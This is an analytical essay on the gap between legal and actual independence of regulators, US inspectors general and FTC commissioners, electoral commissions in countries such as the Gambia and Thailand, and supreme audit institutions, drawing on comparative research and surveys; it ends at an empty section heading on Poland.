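A government unhappy with an agency's statute can try to change it. In a parliamentary system, as Ennser-Jedenastik points out, the governing majority can do so at any time by passing a law, so no regulator is fully independent of that majority.

Portugal is considering changes that would strengthen its regulators. In December 2025 the government created a commission to propose new rules on the appointment of board members and on regulators' budgets (Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *Ana Lourenço appointed to government commission*). The commission announced 20 measures in June 2026 (Católica Porto Business School, *The Portuguese Commission for Strengthening the Independence of Regulatory Bodies presented recommendations*, 2026).

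Coroado and Magalhães (2022), in *Rules or legacies?*, followed the careers of 152 people appointed to 11 Portuguese regulators over three decades and found that differences in formal independence mattered little. Political appointees seemed to be linked to sectors with a history of public control. In finance, a disproportionate share of regulators came from the industry, and many went to work in it afterwards. If old relationships in a sector determine who gets the job, new appointment rules may change little. Eleven agencies in one country are too few to contradict Ennser-Jedenastik's results, but they show that his pattern is not universal.

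### US inspectors general

The US Congress has tried to protect watchdogs inside the executive branch as well as regulators outside it. Inspectors general audit federal departments and agencies and investigate fraud and waste in them. In *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, Kempf and Cabrera (2019) asked whether the protections in the Inspector General Act of 1978 had insulated this work from politics. They counted the audits and investigations that 54 offices completed between April 2005 and September 2015, and checked whether the numbers changed when the presidency, the majority in Congress or the agency's leadership changed.

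Offices whose inspectors general had to be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate had higher output than those whose inspectors general were chosen by the head of the agency they audited. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president. Audits and investigations followed different patterns, and Kempf and Cabrera suggest that audits, which look at programmes before anything has gone wrong, may be inherently more political.

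The study found no evidence of presidents, Congress or agency heads directing the offices' work. Counting reports is also a rough way to measure independence, because an office can publish dozens of harmless audits and avoid the one that would embarrass the president. The study still suggests that the appointment route matters and that the law had not fully insulated these offices, even in a fairly calm decade.

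The law was never meant to insulate inspectors general completely. A president may remove one, but must first notify Congress and give reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021) notes that President Donald Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months in 2020.

In 2025 Trump went much further. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of his administration, counted 17 Senate-confirmed inspectors general whom he had removed by October, all in violation of the legal procedure. He dismissed many of them in January and left most of those posts vacant for more than eight months. A vacancy can suit a president as well as a loyal appointee, since an office without a permanent head is easier to ignore. In early November he reportedly removed the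 acting inspector general of the federal housing finance agency in retaliation for the official's attempt to provide information. The head of that agency had made the mortgage fraud accusation against Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve.

### The removal of commissioners

Members of independent commissions had stronger legal protection than inspectors general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner without giving a cause.

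In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the grounds for removal listed in the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that he dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions with similar protection. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

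A federal district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because the 1935 precedent directly covered her case. The Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear the case. The statute and the precedent protecting commissioners therefore remained in force for more than a year after the dismissals, but they did not keep Slaughter in her job.

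On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. Statutes rank below the Constitution, so a court will not enforce a clause that conflicts with it. The words about neglect and malfeasance can remain in the statute book, but a dismissed commissioner can no longer use them to get the job back. Congress cannot restore the protection by passing the same law again. Restoring it would take a constitutional amendment or a later Supreme Court decision overruling this one.

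The gap between formal and actual independence at the FTC narrowed because formal independence fell to match practice. A researcher who coded only the text of the statute would miss this and still record the commissioners' tenure as secure. The case also complicates Hanretty and Koop's finding about the rule of law. They expected respect for courts to protect regulators, and it may usually do so, but a government that obeys its courts will also benefit when they strike down a protection.

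The FTC has become less independent but has kept its powers. It enforces about 80 statutes, can make binding rules and has won penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In similar cases the Court has struck down only the protection from removal and left the rest of the law in force, which gives the president control of such powers.

### The constitutional arguments

The majority began with the text of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. The president cannot enforce every law alone, and the majority reasoned that he can be responsible for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. It also relied on a debate in the first Congress in 1789, in which James Madison argued that the power of removal belonged to the president and that the legislature could not reduce it.

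Democratic accountability is the more practical part of the argument. If the president controls the agencies, voters know whom to blame when an agency acts badly, and can vote him out. The majority also denied that removal protection keeps politics out of an agency, since an official who need not fear the president may pay more attention to Congress, which controls the agency's budget and powers. In support, the majority quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the three dissenters.

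Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, added that the ideal of neutral experts soon looked naive. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former Republican congressman with close links to timber interests the FTC had investigated. Ennser-Jedenastik's results suggest that European governments make similar appointments. But even if appointments are political, it does not follow that a president should be able to dismiss commissioners at will. A fixed term at least allows commissioners chosen by different presidents to serve together.

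Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that its drafters did not debate the question at their convention. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She argued that in 1789 the House had debated only whether the president had a power of removal at all, not whether Congress could limit it. The majority replied that these were the same question, because Congress cannot restrict a power that comes from the Constitution. Much of the historical dispute depends on this point, because if the first Congress recognised only a default rule, later Congresses were free to make exceptions.

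Another argument for protection is that Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the understanding that no president would control them, and might never have done so otherwise. Gorsuch shared this concern, although he voted with the majority. He noted that Congress had also let agencies make rules and decide disputes, and that the president can now effectively exercise those powers too. Congress would probably need a majority large enough to override a veto to take them back. The Court's majority answered that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power that the Constitution gives to someone else.

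Slaughter argued that Congress should be free to impose reasonable limits on removal. The majority objected that this would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control. The objection is fair, since "reasonable" gives courts little guidance. But the limits of the majority's own rule are also unclear, because it leaves room for an exception for the Federal Reserve. The dissent asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should qualify, and how closely the Federal Reserve must continue to resemble the early national banks on which the exception rests.

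The European evidence gives each side some support on the policy question. Stronger statutes seem to help regulators survive a change of government, but they do not stop governments from appointing party allies. Neither side's constitutional argument depends on whether removal protection works.

### Independence without secure tenure

The president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service. The effects may spread beyond commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, noted that the majority described the president's power to remove subordinates very broadly and made no exception for civil servants. Other precedents still protect civil servants.

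Congress can still make agencies harder to control by other means. It could take back some of their powers or divide those powers among several bodies. It could also require more people to agree before an agency acts, which would add veto players inside the agency. Most commissions reserve some seats for members from outside the president's party, so a supermajority rule could give those members a say in every decision. But the president can now dismiss them and leave their seats empty, so the rule would have to require a supermajority of all seats, not just the occupied ones.

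A quorum rule, which stops an agency from acting when it has too few members, would give the Senate similar leverage. Senators who distrusted the president's nominees could refuse to confirm them until the agency had too few members to act. This would prevent the president from using the agency's powers, but the firms it was supposed to regulate would go unregulated.

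## Electoral management bodies: independent commissions and impartial elections

Governments have a stronger motive to control an election commission than a regulator. They can usually tolerate a regulator's unwelcome decisions, but an honestly run election can remove them from office. Most countries have nevertheless made a body outside the executive responsible for running elections, at least formally.

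### Three models of electoral management

Researchers usually rely on International IDEA's three-model classification. Under the governmental model, the executive organises elections through a ministry, local authorities or both, as in Denmark. Under the independent model, a body separate from the executive organises elections and manages its own budget, though it may still answer to parliament, the courts or the head of state. Under the mixed model, a government department or local authorities run the voting, while a separate body sets policy and supervises them.

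*The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* (Langford, Schiel and Wilson, 2022) counts 113 countries with independent electoral management bodies (EMBs) in 2006 and 130 in 2019. The growth was among democracies, where the number rose from 70 to 90. Among non-democracies, it rose from 43 to 49 by 2014 and then fell to 40. Some of these shifts may reflect countries becoming more or less democratic without changing how they run elections.

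Most long-established democracies still use the governmental or mixed model. Independent commissions spread mainly among countries that began holding competitive elections after the Cold War. *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?*, by James, Loeber and colleagues, describes agreement among international advisers at the time that a fragile new democracy needed an independent commission to keep the government from interfering. Most research on whether such commissions work came many years later, and its results are mixed.

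Langford and colleagues plotted V-Dem's expert ratings of EMBs' actual autonomy from 1950 to 2019 and found no increase comparable to the spread of independent commissions. Ratings of capacity, meaning staff and resources, did rise clearly, especially in democracies from the late 1970s. Governments seem to have been more willing to fund commissions well than to let them act independently.

### Formal independence and clean elections

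Birch and Van Ham tested whether elections are cleaner where electoral commissions are independent. Their data cover 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012 in 156 electoral regimes, nearly all of them countries. They scored the integrity of each election from 0 (most abuses) to 4 (fewest) by averaging expert ratings of vote buying, government intimidation, election violence and other irregularities.

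Of the 151 countries with legal data, 102 (67.5 per cent) had a formally independent EMB, 25 had a governmental one and 24 had a mixed one. V-Dem's experts gave this picture of how EMBs behaved in practice:

| Experts' judgement of the EMB | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| Under the government's control | 12% |
| Somewhat partial | 12% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Almost impartial | 31% |
| Independent and impartial | 29% |

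The 67.5 per cent figure is a share of countries and the 29 per cent figure is a share of elections, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between law and practice. Some of the impartial EMBs were government ministries rather than independent commissions. If "almost impartial" EMBs are included, the share of elections rises from 29 to 60 per cent.

The formal independence of electoral management bodies had no significant effect on election integrity (the estimate was slightly negative), but their actual autonomy had a strong effect. Moving from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest was associated with a 1.3-point increase in integrity, about a third of the scale. Bodies with more staff and resources also ran cleaner elections, while the presence of international observers made no significant difference.

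The result for formal independence is weaker evidence against legal protection than it looks. In the raw data, countries with governmental EMBs had cleaner elections than countries with independent ones, probably because many of the countries with governmental EMBs were established democracies. When Birch and Van Ham excluded established democracies, the relationship between formal independence and clean elections became positive but was still not statistically significant. Many of the remaining countries had created independent commissions because their elections already had problems, which makes the commissions look less effective than they may be.

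The legal measure was also crude. It recorded each country's model once, in 2006, and the regression merged the governmental and mixed models. A country that created its commission in 2000 would count as having had one in 1990. Birch and Van Ham repeated the test on elections from 2007 to 2012 and got much the same result, so the timing is not the main problem. But even the original three categories do not distinguish a commission whose members the president picks alone from one whose members need broad support and have secure terms.

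The results for law and practice also come from different comparisons. To estimate the effect of actual autonomy, Birch and Van Ham followed each country over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the country, such as its colonial history. They had only one measurement of legal autonomy for each country, so they could not test its effect this way. They had to use a model that also compares countries with one another, although a standard statistical test indicated that the first method was more suitable.

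Their regression also held actual autonomy constant when estimating the effect of the law. If a good law improves elections by making the commission freer in practice, the estimate excludes that benefit. The result therefore shows that the independent model adds little to election integrity beyond any effect it has through actual autonomy, but it doesn't show whether the law makes commissions more autonomous.

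The figure of 1.3 points also calls for caution. V-Dem's election experts rate both the EMB and the abuses, so an expert with a low opinion of an election may give both worse ratings. And politicians who respect elections may both leave the commission alone and refrain from buying votes, without one causing the other.

### Courts, media and civil society

Other institutions can limit the damage a biased EMB does. Candidates can challenge its decisions in court, journalists can report its abuses, and civic groups can send observers to polling stations. Birch and Van Ham tested whether these checks matter more when the EMB is weak, using ratings of courts, media and civil society from a separate human rights dataset.

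Courts, civil society and the media all had a strong positive link with election integrity when the autonomy of the electoral management body (EMB) was very low. The link weakened as autonomy increased. For courts and civil society, it was no longer significant above a score of about 2 on the 0 to 4 autonomy scale. For the media, it remained significant until about 3, where experts regard the EMB as almost fully autonomous. Experts still judged 35 per cent of elections free and fair where the EMB's autonomy was in some doubt, compared with 19 per cent where the EMB was clearly partial.

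Partly independent courts and partly free civic groups did not significantly improve elections, but partly free media did. When Birch and Van Ham switched to V-Dem's measures of courts, media and civil society, the results for courts and media held, but civil society no longer mattered more where the EMB was weak. The evidence that civil society can make up for a weak EMB is therefore the weakest of the three.

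The Gambia is an example of courts filling this role. Yahya Jammeh took power in a coup in 1994 and won a presidential election two years later. A new constitution let the president choose the members of the nominally independent electoral commission, whose autonomy score was rarely above 1.5 from 1996. The government harassed independent newspapers with high licence fees and threats of closure, and civic groups were weak, but judges kept more of their freedom.

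In September 2005 the commission decided to let people with a valid voter's card vote in four by-elections even if their names were missing from the main voter register. Four opposition leaders sued, arguing that this would make the by-elections unfair. The High Court ruled against the commission the day before the vote because the practice could enable fraud. Election integrity stayed fairly high from 2002 to 2011 and then declined.

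One ruling on four by-elections is weak evidence for a claim about a decade. Jammeh's party won every national election in this period comfortably, and a ruler who expects to win has less need to stuff ballot boxes. The integrity score would also leave out some of the ways he gained an unfair advantage, such as restricting the press. Courts still play a role in Gambian elections, and special courts reviewed disputes over the voter register before the presidential election of 5 December 2026. The commission's chairman promised not to interfere with the courts, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). Kossonou's *Élection présidentielle en Gambie* (2026) reports more than 1.1 million expected voters for that election.

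Malawi is a clearer case because the court's ruling led to a change of government. The constitutional court overturned the result of the 2019 election, finding that the electoral commission had announced it before dealing with complaints. Despite political threats, the judges ordered a new vote within 150 days. The opposition won and took power peacefully. Langford and colleagues cite the ruling as an example of how strong judicial review might strengthen electoral commissions and, through them, democracy.

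### Finer measures of the law

A more detailed measure of the law might predict a commission's behaviour better than the three-model label. Cheeseman and Elklit propose eleven criteria in three groups: a commission's institutional position and leadership, its functions and decisions, and its finances. Carolien van Ham, who co-wrote the study of 1,047 elections, took a similar approach with Holly Ann Garnett in *Building impartial electoral management?* (2019).

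Van Ham and Garnett divided formal independence into four dimensions: institutional, personnel, financial and functional. A commission would rate highly if, for instance, the constitution guaranteed its independence, its members had secure terms, it controlled its own budget and it had a broad mandate. Their data came from a survey that 78 electoral organisations in 72 countries answered between July 2016 and October 2017. They tested whether these legal features predicted actual independence, the link the earlier regression could not show.

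The 2019 study found that better legal design went with slightly more independence in practice, but summaries of this result differ. James, Garnett and Campion write in their 2024 slides, *Academic Research on EMB Independence*, that formal independence "affected" actual independence. The article for general readers by James, Loeber and colleagues, including van Ham and Garnett, calls actual independence "only weakly related" to institutional design. Desatova and Alexander quote almost the same words from the study itself. The descriptions are compatible, since an effect can be weak, but the study's own wording is the better guide.

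Van Ham and Garnett found no evidence that formal independence directly improved elections, but actual independence was associated with significantly higher election integrity. They warned that they had taken little account of each country's political context and that considering it more fully might change their findings. With only 72 countries, they could hardly have tested whether a secure term of office matters more under some kinds of regime than others.

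Langford and colleagues found an even weaker link, with a correlation of only 0.08 between a country's model and its EMB's actual autonomy, though they used the old three-model classification. Among West European regulators, the correlation between formal and actual independence was also close to zero, but Hanretty and Koop found a positive effect after allowing for differences between countries. The same could be true of EMBs, because many established democracies combine a governmental model with impartial administration.

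The correlation between the autonomy of electoral management bodies and judicial independence was 0.78. Independent courts may protect a commission by striking down attempts to interfere with it. But politicians who accept limits on their power will probably respect both institutions, and in that case neither protects the other. Langford and colleagues regard protection by the courts as a possible explanation that needs more research.

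An analysis of 153 countries from 1950 to 2019 examined widespread concern that an election would not be free and fair, and widespread violence around it. Establishing an independent commission, or writing one into the constitution, had no clear benefit for either outcome. In democracies, however, a commission's capacity mattered. As capacity rose from the lowest level to the average, the estimated chance of widespread concern fell from 70 to about 42 per cent, and that of widespread violence from 72 to 32 per cent. When people don't trust a commission to be competent, they are likely to see a mistake such as a missing ballot box as theft.

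Nascimento (2026), in *Do Formal rules matter?*, examined three legal features of electoral management bodies (EMBs) across 157 national elections: executive control, formal oversight by political parties, and secure tenure for the EMB's head. He reports that EMBs tended to have more autonomy in practice when their heads had secure tenure, and less when parties had formal oversight. Unexpectedly, executive control was also associated with more autonomy. He suggests this may be because some democratic governments invest in competent electoral administration to strengthen their own authority.

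His model explains 84 per cent of the variation in autonomy, but we can infer little about the law from this because one of the other factors, V-Dem's index of democracy, already includes the ratings of EMB autonomy. The model therefore partly predicts autonomy from itself. His estimate of how far autonomy improves elections is also hard to use, because the row labels in his results table do not match his text and the table omits the autonomy coefficient he discusses. The study offers tentative, plausible evidence that secure tenure helps, but it does not overturn the finding that legal design is a weak predictor.

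### Regions and regimes where design may matter more

The law can make more difference in some places than a weak average suggests. In *Electoral governance matters* (2008), Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo studied Latin American elections since 1980. Comparing countries within one region avoids some of the distortion that Denmark and similar democracies cause in worldwide data. They found that elections were more often free and fair where the commission was independent and professional and where appointments were non-partisan. Even in this region, the commission's conduct was a better predictor than its legal status.

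In *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015), van Ham and Lindberg found that formal independence had a significant positive effect on the quality of elections in non-democratic regimes. A plausible reason is that taking elections away from an authoritarian government's interior ministry removes at least one direct line of command. A long-established democracy may have a civil service that runs fair elections under any model, so a separate commission would improve little.

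The political scientist Pippa Norris found no such effect in work published the same year. She suggested that a formally independent EMB may be window-dressing for an authoritarian government. The disagreement is hard to settle because more than 80 per cent of the non-democratic regimes that hold regular elections have formally independent EMBs. That leaves few regimes without one for comparison, and those few may differ from the rest in many other ways.

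### Thailand's protected commission

Desatova and Alexander make a more troubling argument than Norris, that formal independence can do harm in a polarised country where powerful groups outside party politics want to control elections. Thailand's commission has nearly every legal feature that van Ham and Garnett expected to produce actual independence, but once the junta and its allies controlled appointments, those features protected their control of it.

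Politicians and the public had a strong say in choosing the commission's first members, who ran the 2001 election without interference. Thaksin Shinawatra, a populist, won, and the old elite of monarchy, military and bureaucracy came to see him as a threat. The next commissioners were chosen after his rise in a heavily politicised process, and the Supreme Court jailed three of the five for electoral malpractice. The army removed Thaksin in 2006.

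The commissioners the junta then appointed ran fairly clean elections in 2007 and 2011, and pro-Thaksin parties won both. Between those elections, however, the commissioners brought cases that allowed judges to dissolve two pro-Thaksin parties. When Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra, Thaksin's sister, called an early election for 2014, the commissioners openly resisted holding it. Desatova and Alexander accuse them of sabotaging it. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote, and another coup followed.

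The commission was therefore independent of the government in 2014 but not impartial. If a ministry had been running the election, Yingluck's government could have ordered the ministry to go ahead with it. Instead, the commissioners' secure terms and separate budget allowed them to obstruct an elected government on behalf of people voters could not remove.

Thailand's election of March 2019 was the first after the 2014 coup. A new constitution tied each party's share of national party seats to its votes in local constituencies, but the commission did not explain beforehand how it would calculate the shares. Most observers expected a party to need about 70,000 votes for a seat. Weeks after the vote, the commission chose a formula that gave seats to eleven tiny parties, one of which had won only 33,754 votes. These parties backed the junta's leader, General Prayuth Chan-o-cha, who became prime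 minister with the help of 250 senators the junta had appointed.

The commission also treated parties differently for similar conduct. Future Forward, a new party opposed to the junta, had borrowed 191 million baht from its leader. The commissioners accepted loans to 31 other parties but called this one an illegal donation above the 10 million baht limit, although the law did not mention loans. The Constitutional Court agreed and dissolved Future Forward, which had won more than 6.3 million votes.

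A petition to impeach the commissioners failed despite more than 800,000 signatures. The commissioners responded to protests by suing activists for defamation. In principle they could be removed for corruption or serious misconduct, but only if courts and watchdogs close to the same elite cooperated. Rules that make commissioners hard to remove protect them from a hostile government, but also from justified complaints.

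The events of 2014 are better evidence than the 2019 election that formal independence caused the problem, because in 2014 the commission and the elected government were on opposite sides. In 2019 the junta was itself the government, so a ministry running the election would have taken its orders too, and Desatova and Alexander accept that direct control might not have changed the commissioners' conduct. But the jailing of Thaksin-era commissioners suggests that control by elected politicians might have produced a different bias.

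Some researchers would therefore give the parties a formal share in running elections. A study of Mexico's electoral institute suggests that party nominees may work better than neutral experts in a polarised country, because rivals can watch each other. Langford and colleagues also describe a theoretical argument that, where violence is likely, a commission moderately biased towards the government may do more good than a neutral one, since both sides may find its result easier to accept. Such designs depend on a balance between the parties. Nascimento's finding that party oversight reduces autonomy is a warning about what can happen without that balance. Desatova and Alexander doubt that party nominees would have been enough to prevent collusion in Thailand.

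### Recent losses of autonomy

V-Dem's clean elections index is now falling in more than twenty countries, according to Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough*. In 25 countries, electoral management bodies have lost independence from the executive to a statistically significant degree. Government intimidation around elections is a problem in 21 countries, while voting irregularities affect at least eight. Control of the body that runs elections therefore seems to be a more common problem than fraud at the polling station.

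V-Dem's latest dataset covers 179 countries (V-Dem Institute, *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*), so most countries have not had a measurable loss of EMB autonomy. Growing pessimism among experts, which Little and Meng suspected, could more easily explain a small drop in the world average than large falls in individual countries.

The ratings can also lag behind events. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a dramatic decline in American democracy but treats elections as largely unaffected so far. V-Dem scores election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, so those scores could not change for the United States in 2025. The next scores will come from the midterm elections of November 2026.

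Some of the 25 governments may also have weakened their commissions' legal protection, so the gap between law and practice has not necessarily widened. International IDEA would not change a commission's label if the government shortened commissioners' terms or took over their selection but left the commission outside the executive. Researchers would have to compare each country's election laws before and after its decline to find out whether the government broke them or rewrote them.

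## Audit institutions: budgets, staff and access to information

A government can weaken an audit office at less political risk than an election commission, because voters are much more likely to notice a flawed election than an audit that never took place. The government may not need to dismiss the auditor, since auditors depend on other parts of the state for the money, staff and documents they need to work.

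A supreme audit institution (SAI) does up to three kinds of audit. Financial audits check whether the government's accounts are accurate, compliance audits check whether officials obeyed the law when raising and spending money, and performance audits check whether a programme achieved its aims at a reasonable cost. *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index 2021 Global Synthesis Report* (World Bank, 2021) distinguishes three models of SAI. In Britain and many other Commonwealth countries, an auditor general reports to parliament. France, Italy and most of Latin America have a court of accounts, which can also hold officials liable for irregularities. Japan, South Korea and Indonesia have audit boards whose members decide jointly.

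### The Lima and Mexico declarations

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which has 195 members, has set out what independence requires in two declarations. The Lima Declaration of 1977 holds that auditors must be free from outside influence and that the law must protect them from it. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned this idea into eight principles. They appear in full in OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), a non-profit body that supports audit institutions. In brief, an audit institution should have:

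1. a legal framework that protects its independence and works in practice;
2. secure tenure and legal immunity for its head and board members;
3. a broad mandate and a free choice of what to audit and how;
4. unrestricted access to information;
5. the right and duty to report on its work;
6. control over the content, timing and publication of its reports;
7. an effective system for following up its recommendations;
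8. control of its own finances and management, with enough money and staff.

The first principle of INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration covers both formal and actual independence, so a government that passes a good law but ignores it does not meet the standard. The eighth principle, on resources, goes beyond Hanretty and Koop's definition of independence, since auditors can be free of political influence but short of money. Neither the Mexico Declaration nor the earlier Lima Declaration binds governments. INTOSAI is a non-governmental organisation, though two United Nations resolutions, from 2011 and 2014, recognise the importance of independent audit institutions.

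### The World Bank's index

Between October 2019 and May 2021, World Bank staff scored audit institutions in 118 countries on ten indicators. A country received 1 point for each indicator it fully met, 0.5 for each it partly met and 0 for each it did not meet. Staff used laws, audit reports and earlier assessments, and relied on their own judgement where law and practice differed widely. The Bank wanted to cover its borrowers, so the index leaves out the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and nearly all of the European Union (Croatia and Romania are included).

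| Indicator | Average score | Countries with full score |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to decide the scope of audits | 0.86 | 86 |
| Audit mandate | 0.83 | 83 |
| Access to records and information | 0.82 | 78 |
| Right and duty to report | 0.80 | 78 |
| Operational autonomy | 0.75 | 64 |
| Types of audit carried out | 0.73 | 62 |
| Constitutional and legal framework | 0.66 | 49 |
| Transparent appointment of the head | 0.58 | 46 |
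| Staffing autonomy | 0.50 | 22 |
| Financial autonomy | 0.49 | 28 |

Only South Africa and Seychelles fully met all ten indicators. Scores were generally high for auditors' powers and low for the means to use them, with scores for the legal framework in between. A full score on the legal framework required the constitution to protect the institution and its head, and the government to respect those protections. Unlike indices that score only legal texts, this index combines law and practice in a single indicator, so it cannot show the gap between them.

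A low score for money or staff does not always indicate political control. For a full score on finance, an audit institution had to be able to propose its own budget, receive the approved money and appeal directly to the legislature if the amount was too small. For a full score on staffing, it had to control its auditors' selection and pay. The World Bank attributes many shortfalls to general civil service rules on hiring and pay, which may not have been intended to restrict auditors but can still leave institutions without the specialists they need.

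China, Russia and Azerbaijan all scored 9 or 9.5 on the index, but none of its indicators directly measures whether auditors avoid findings that would embarrass the country's leaders. An authoritarian ruler may willingly give auditors wide powers and good access to records because audits help to control lower officials. Such auditors could score well without being independent in Hanretty and Koop's sense, which excludes deference to politicians' wishes.

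In the World Bank's figures, countries with higher income per person tended to have higher total scores. The correlation was 0.34, which is modest but very unlikely to arise by chance among 118 countries. The Bank also concludes that independence does not significantly depend on income and is "a simple matter of choice for a country", but these figures do not support that. Some poor countries scored higher than much richer ones, so poverty does not rule out an independent auditor, but it seems to make one less likely.

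The second edition, the World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2024), is a two-page brief on an assessment of 120 countries completed in 2023. It contains no scores or list of countries. The Bank still names staffing and financial autonomy as weak points. In *Perspectives from the World Bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index*, El-Chami, a governance specialist at the Bank, reports progress on transparency and operational autonomy but adds that in many countries the gap between formal independence and practice "remains wide". Without published scores, outsiders cannot check how much progress there was or where.

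### What auditors report about their own independence

Every three years IDI surveys the world's audit institutions. For its *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), 166 institutions answered a questionnaire with 170 main questions, a response rate of about 85 per cent measured against INTOSAI's 195 members. The questions cover legal protection, budgets, access to information and interference by the executive, among other subjects.

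| Answer in the 2023 survey | Share of audit institutions |
|---|---|
| The law sets conditions for appointing the head | 92% |
| The law protects the head's tenure and immunity | 80% |
| The executive interfered with the head's work | 10% |
| Severe interference in the choice of audits | 15% |
| The executive interfered in the budget process | 44% |
| Full access to information | 46% |
| Full control over the approved budget | 41% |
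| Budget proposal goes straight to the legislature | 20% |

The heads of audit institutions therefore seem better protected than the institutions' budgets or access to information. However, the questions are not strictly comparable, because "interference" in the budget includes cuts to the amount an institution asked for, and most public bodies ask for more than they receive. A cut is better evidence of political pressure if other agencies' budgets are not cut, and the World Bank's scorers made that comparison.

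IDI reported a decline in independence for the third survey in a row. The average score in 2023 was 73 out of 100, and among institutions that had also answered in 2020 it fell by one point. Some parts of the index fell further. The score for financial and administrative autonomy dropped four points to 62, and the scores for access to information and for freedom to choose and conduct audits each dropped three. The scores for the legal framework and freedom to publish each dropped two. Legal protection of the institutions' heads had the highest score, 86, which was slightly higher than before.

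Over a longer period, access to information has changed the most. The share of audit institutions reporting full access fell from 70 per cent in 2017 to 46 per cent in 2023. Emergency laws during the COVID-19 pandemic might explain part of the fall, but IDI found no clear difference in access between auditors who had examined pandemic spending and those who had not. Access was generally better in countries where officials applied the law impartially.

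IDI's survey offers little support for its further conclusion that interference is rising. The shares of audit institutions reporting budget interference and severe interference in the choice of audits were the same as in 2020. Earlier surveys, quoted by the World Bank, put budget interference at 41 per cent in 2014 and 64 per cent in 2017, so the figure has gone up and down. IDI also cites a rise in complaints to it about threats to independence, from three in 2020 to seven or eight a year between 2021 and 2023. Some of that increase may have come from more auditors learning that they could complain.

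No newer edition exists yet. IDI (2026) planned to run the next survey during 2026 and publish the results in early 2027.

### Can auditors judge their own independence?

Auditors know about obstacles that leave little public trace and that outside experts may never hear of, such as a ministry that sends half a file or a finance department that releases money three months late. In the World Bank's assessment, 66 per cent of countries earned full marks for access to information, whereas only 46 per cent of the auditors in IDI's survey said they had full access. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Bank did not count isolated refusals that auditors later overcame and the two groups of countries differ. But they are consistent with auditors noticing obstacles that outsiders miss.

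Survey answers from audit institutions can be biased in either direction. A head who owes the job to the president has little reason to report interference, and may not regard a friendly telephone call as interference. Nearly half of those surveyed described their budget as inadequate, but heads who want more money have a reason to say so. Auditors in the most serious trouble may not reply, and IDI acknowledges that changes at an institution can stop it from taking part.

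The audit institutions that answer also change from one survey to the next. Between 2020 and 2023, the share of Pacific audit institutions with a right to appeal to a supreme court against interference fell from 56 to 39 per cent. IDI thinks this could partly reflect a change in who replied. For its overall score, IDI removed this problem by comparing only the institutions that answered both times, but this leaves out any that dropped out.

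IDI compared the answers with ratings from V-Dem's country experts. Freedom to choose audits was almost twice as common in liberal democracies as in closed autocracies, so the answers seem to reflect real differences. If auditors under authoritarian governments are reluctant to complain, the true difference may be larger.

### Why legal guarantees are applied unevenly

For a study published in May 2026, the OECD and IDI collected questionnaires from 50 audit institutions and visited six countries: Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Liberia, Morocco and Paraguay. They wanted to know how informal factors, such as political habits, working relationships and reputation, affect the way governments apply the law.

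When audit institutions named factors that strengthened their independence, 58 per cent of the answers were informal and 42 per cent were legal. When they named factors that interfered with it, 57 per cent of the answers concerned the law. The study's summary highlights only the first result, as evidence that formal safeguards are not enough. The second suggests that many auditors still regard bad laws as their main obstacle. These are shares of answers from 50 institutions and reflect auditors' beliefs, so they do not show what would happen if a law or a relationship changed.

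The interviews suggest several reasons why a guarantee may fail in practice. The most direct is that the executive often influences the budget of the body that audits it. In IDI's survey, 74 per cent of audit institutions had to send their budget proposal to the finance ministry first. Ministers can reduce the auditors' capacity through an ordinary budget decision, and may cite fiscal rules without explaining why they chose to cut the audit budget in particular.

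Weak administration can also undermine independence without anyone intending it. Where ministries keep poor accounts or lack proper internal controls, people come to expect the auditors to fix the problem, and the auditors become involved in managing the finances they are supposed to judge. OECD/IDI contrast this with Estonia, where public bodies use a common set of accounts and report to a central system, so external auditors can concentrate on checking.

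Other guarantees fail because nobody enforces them. Only 43 per cent of audit institutions in the 2023 survey could take a complaint about executive interference to a supreme court or similar body. Parliament could defend its auditor instead, but some parliaments lack the staff to analyse audit reports or the interest to follow them up. The OECD and IDI argue that a good reputation helps protect auditors, because politicians do themselves more political damage by attacking auditors whom the public trusts. They also observe that governments often try to damage an audit institution's credibility before trying to weaken its independence.

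### Poland, 2019 to 2023

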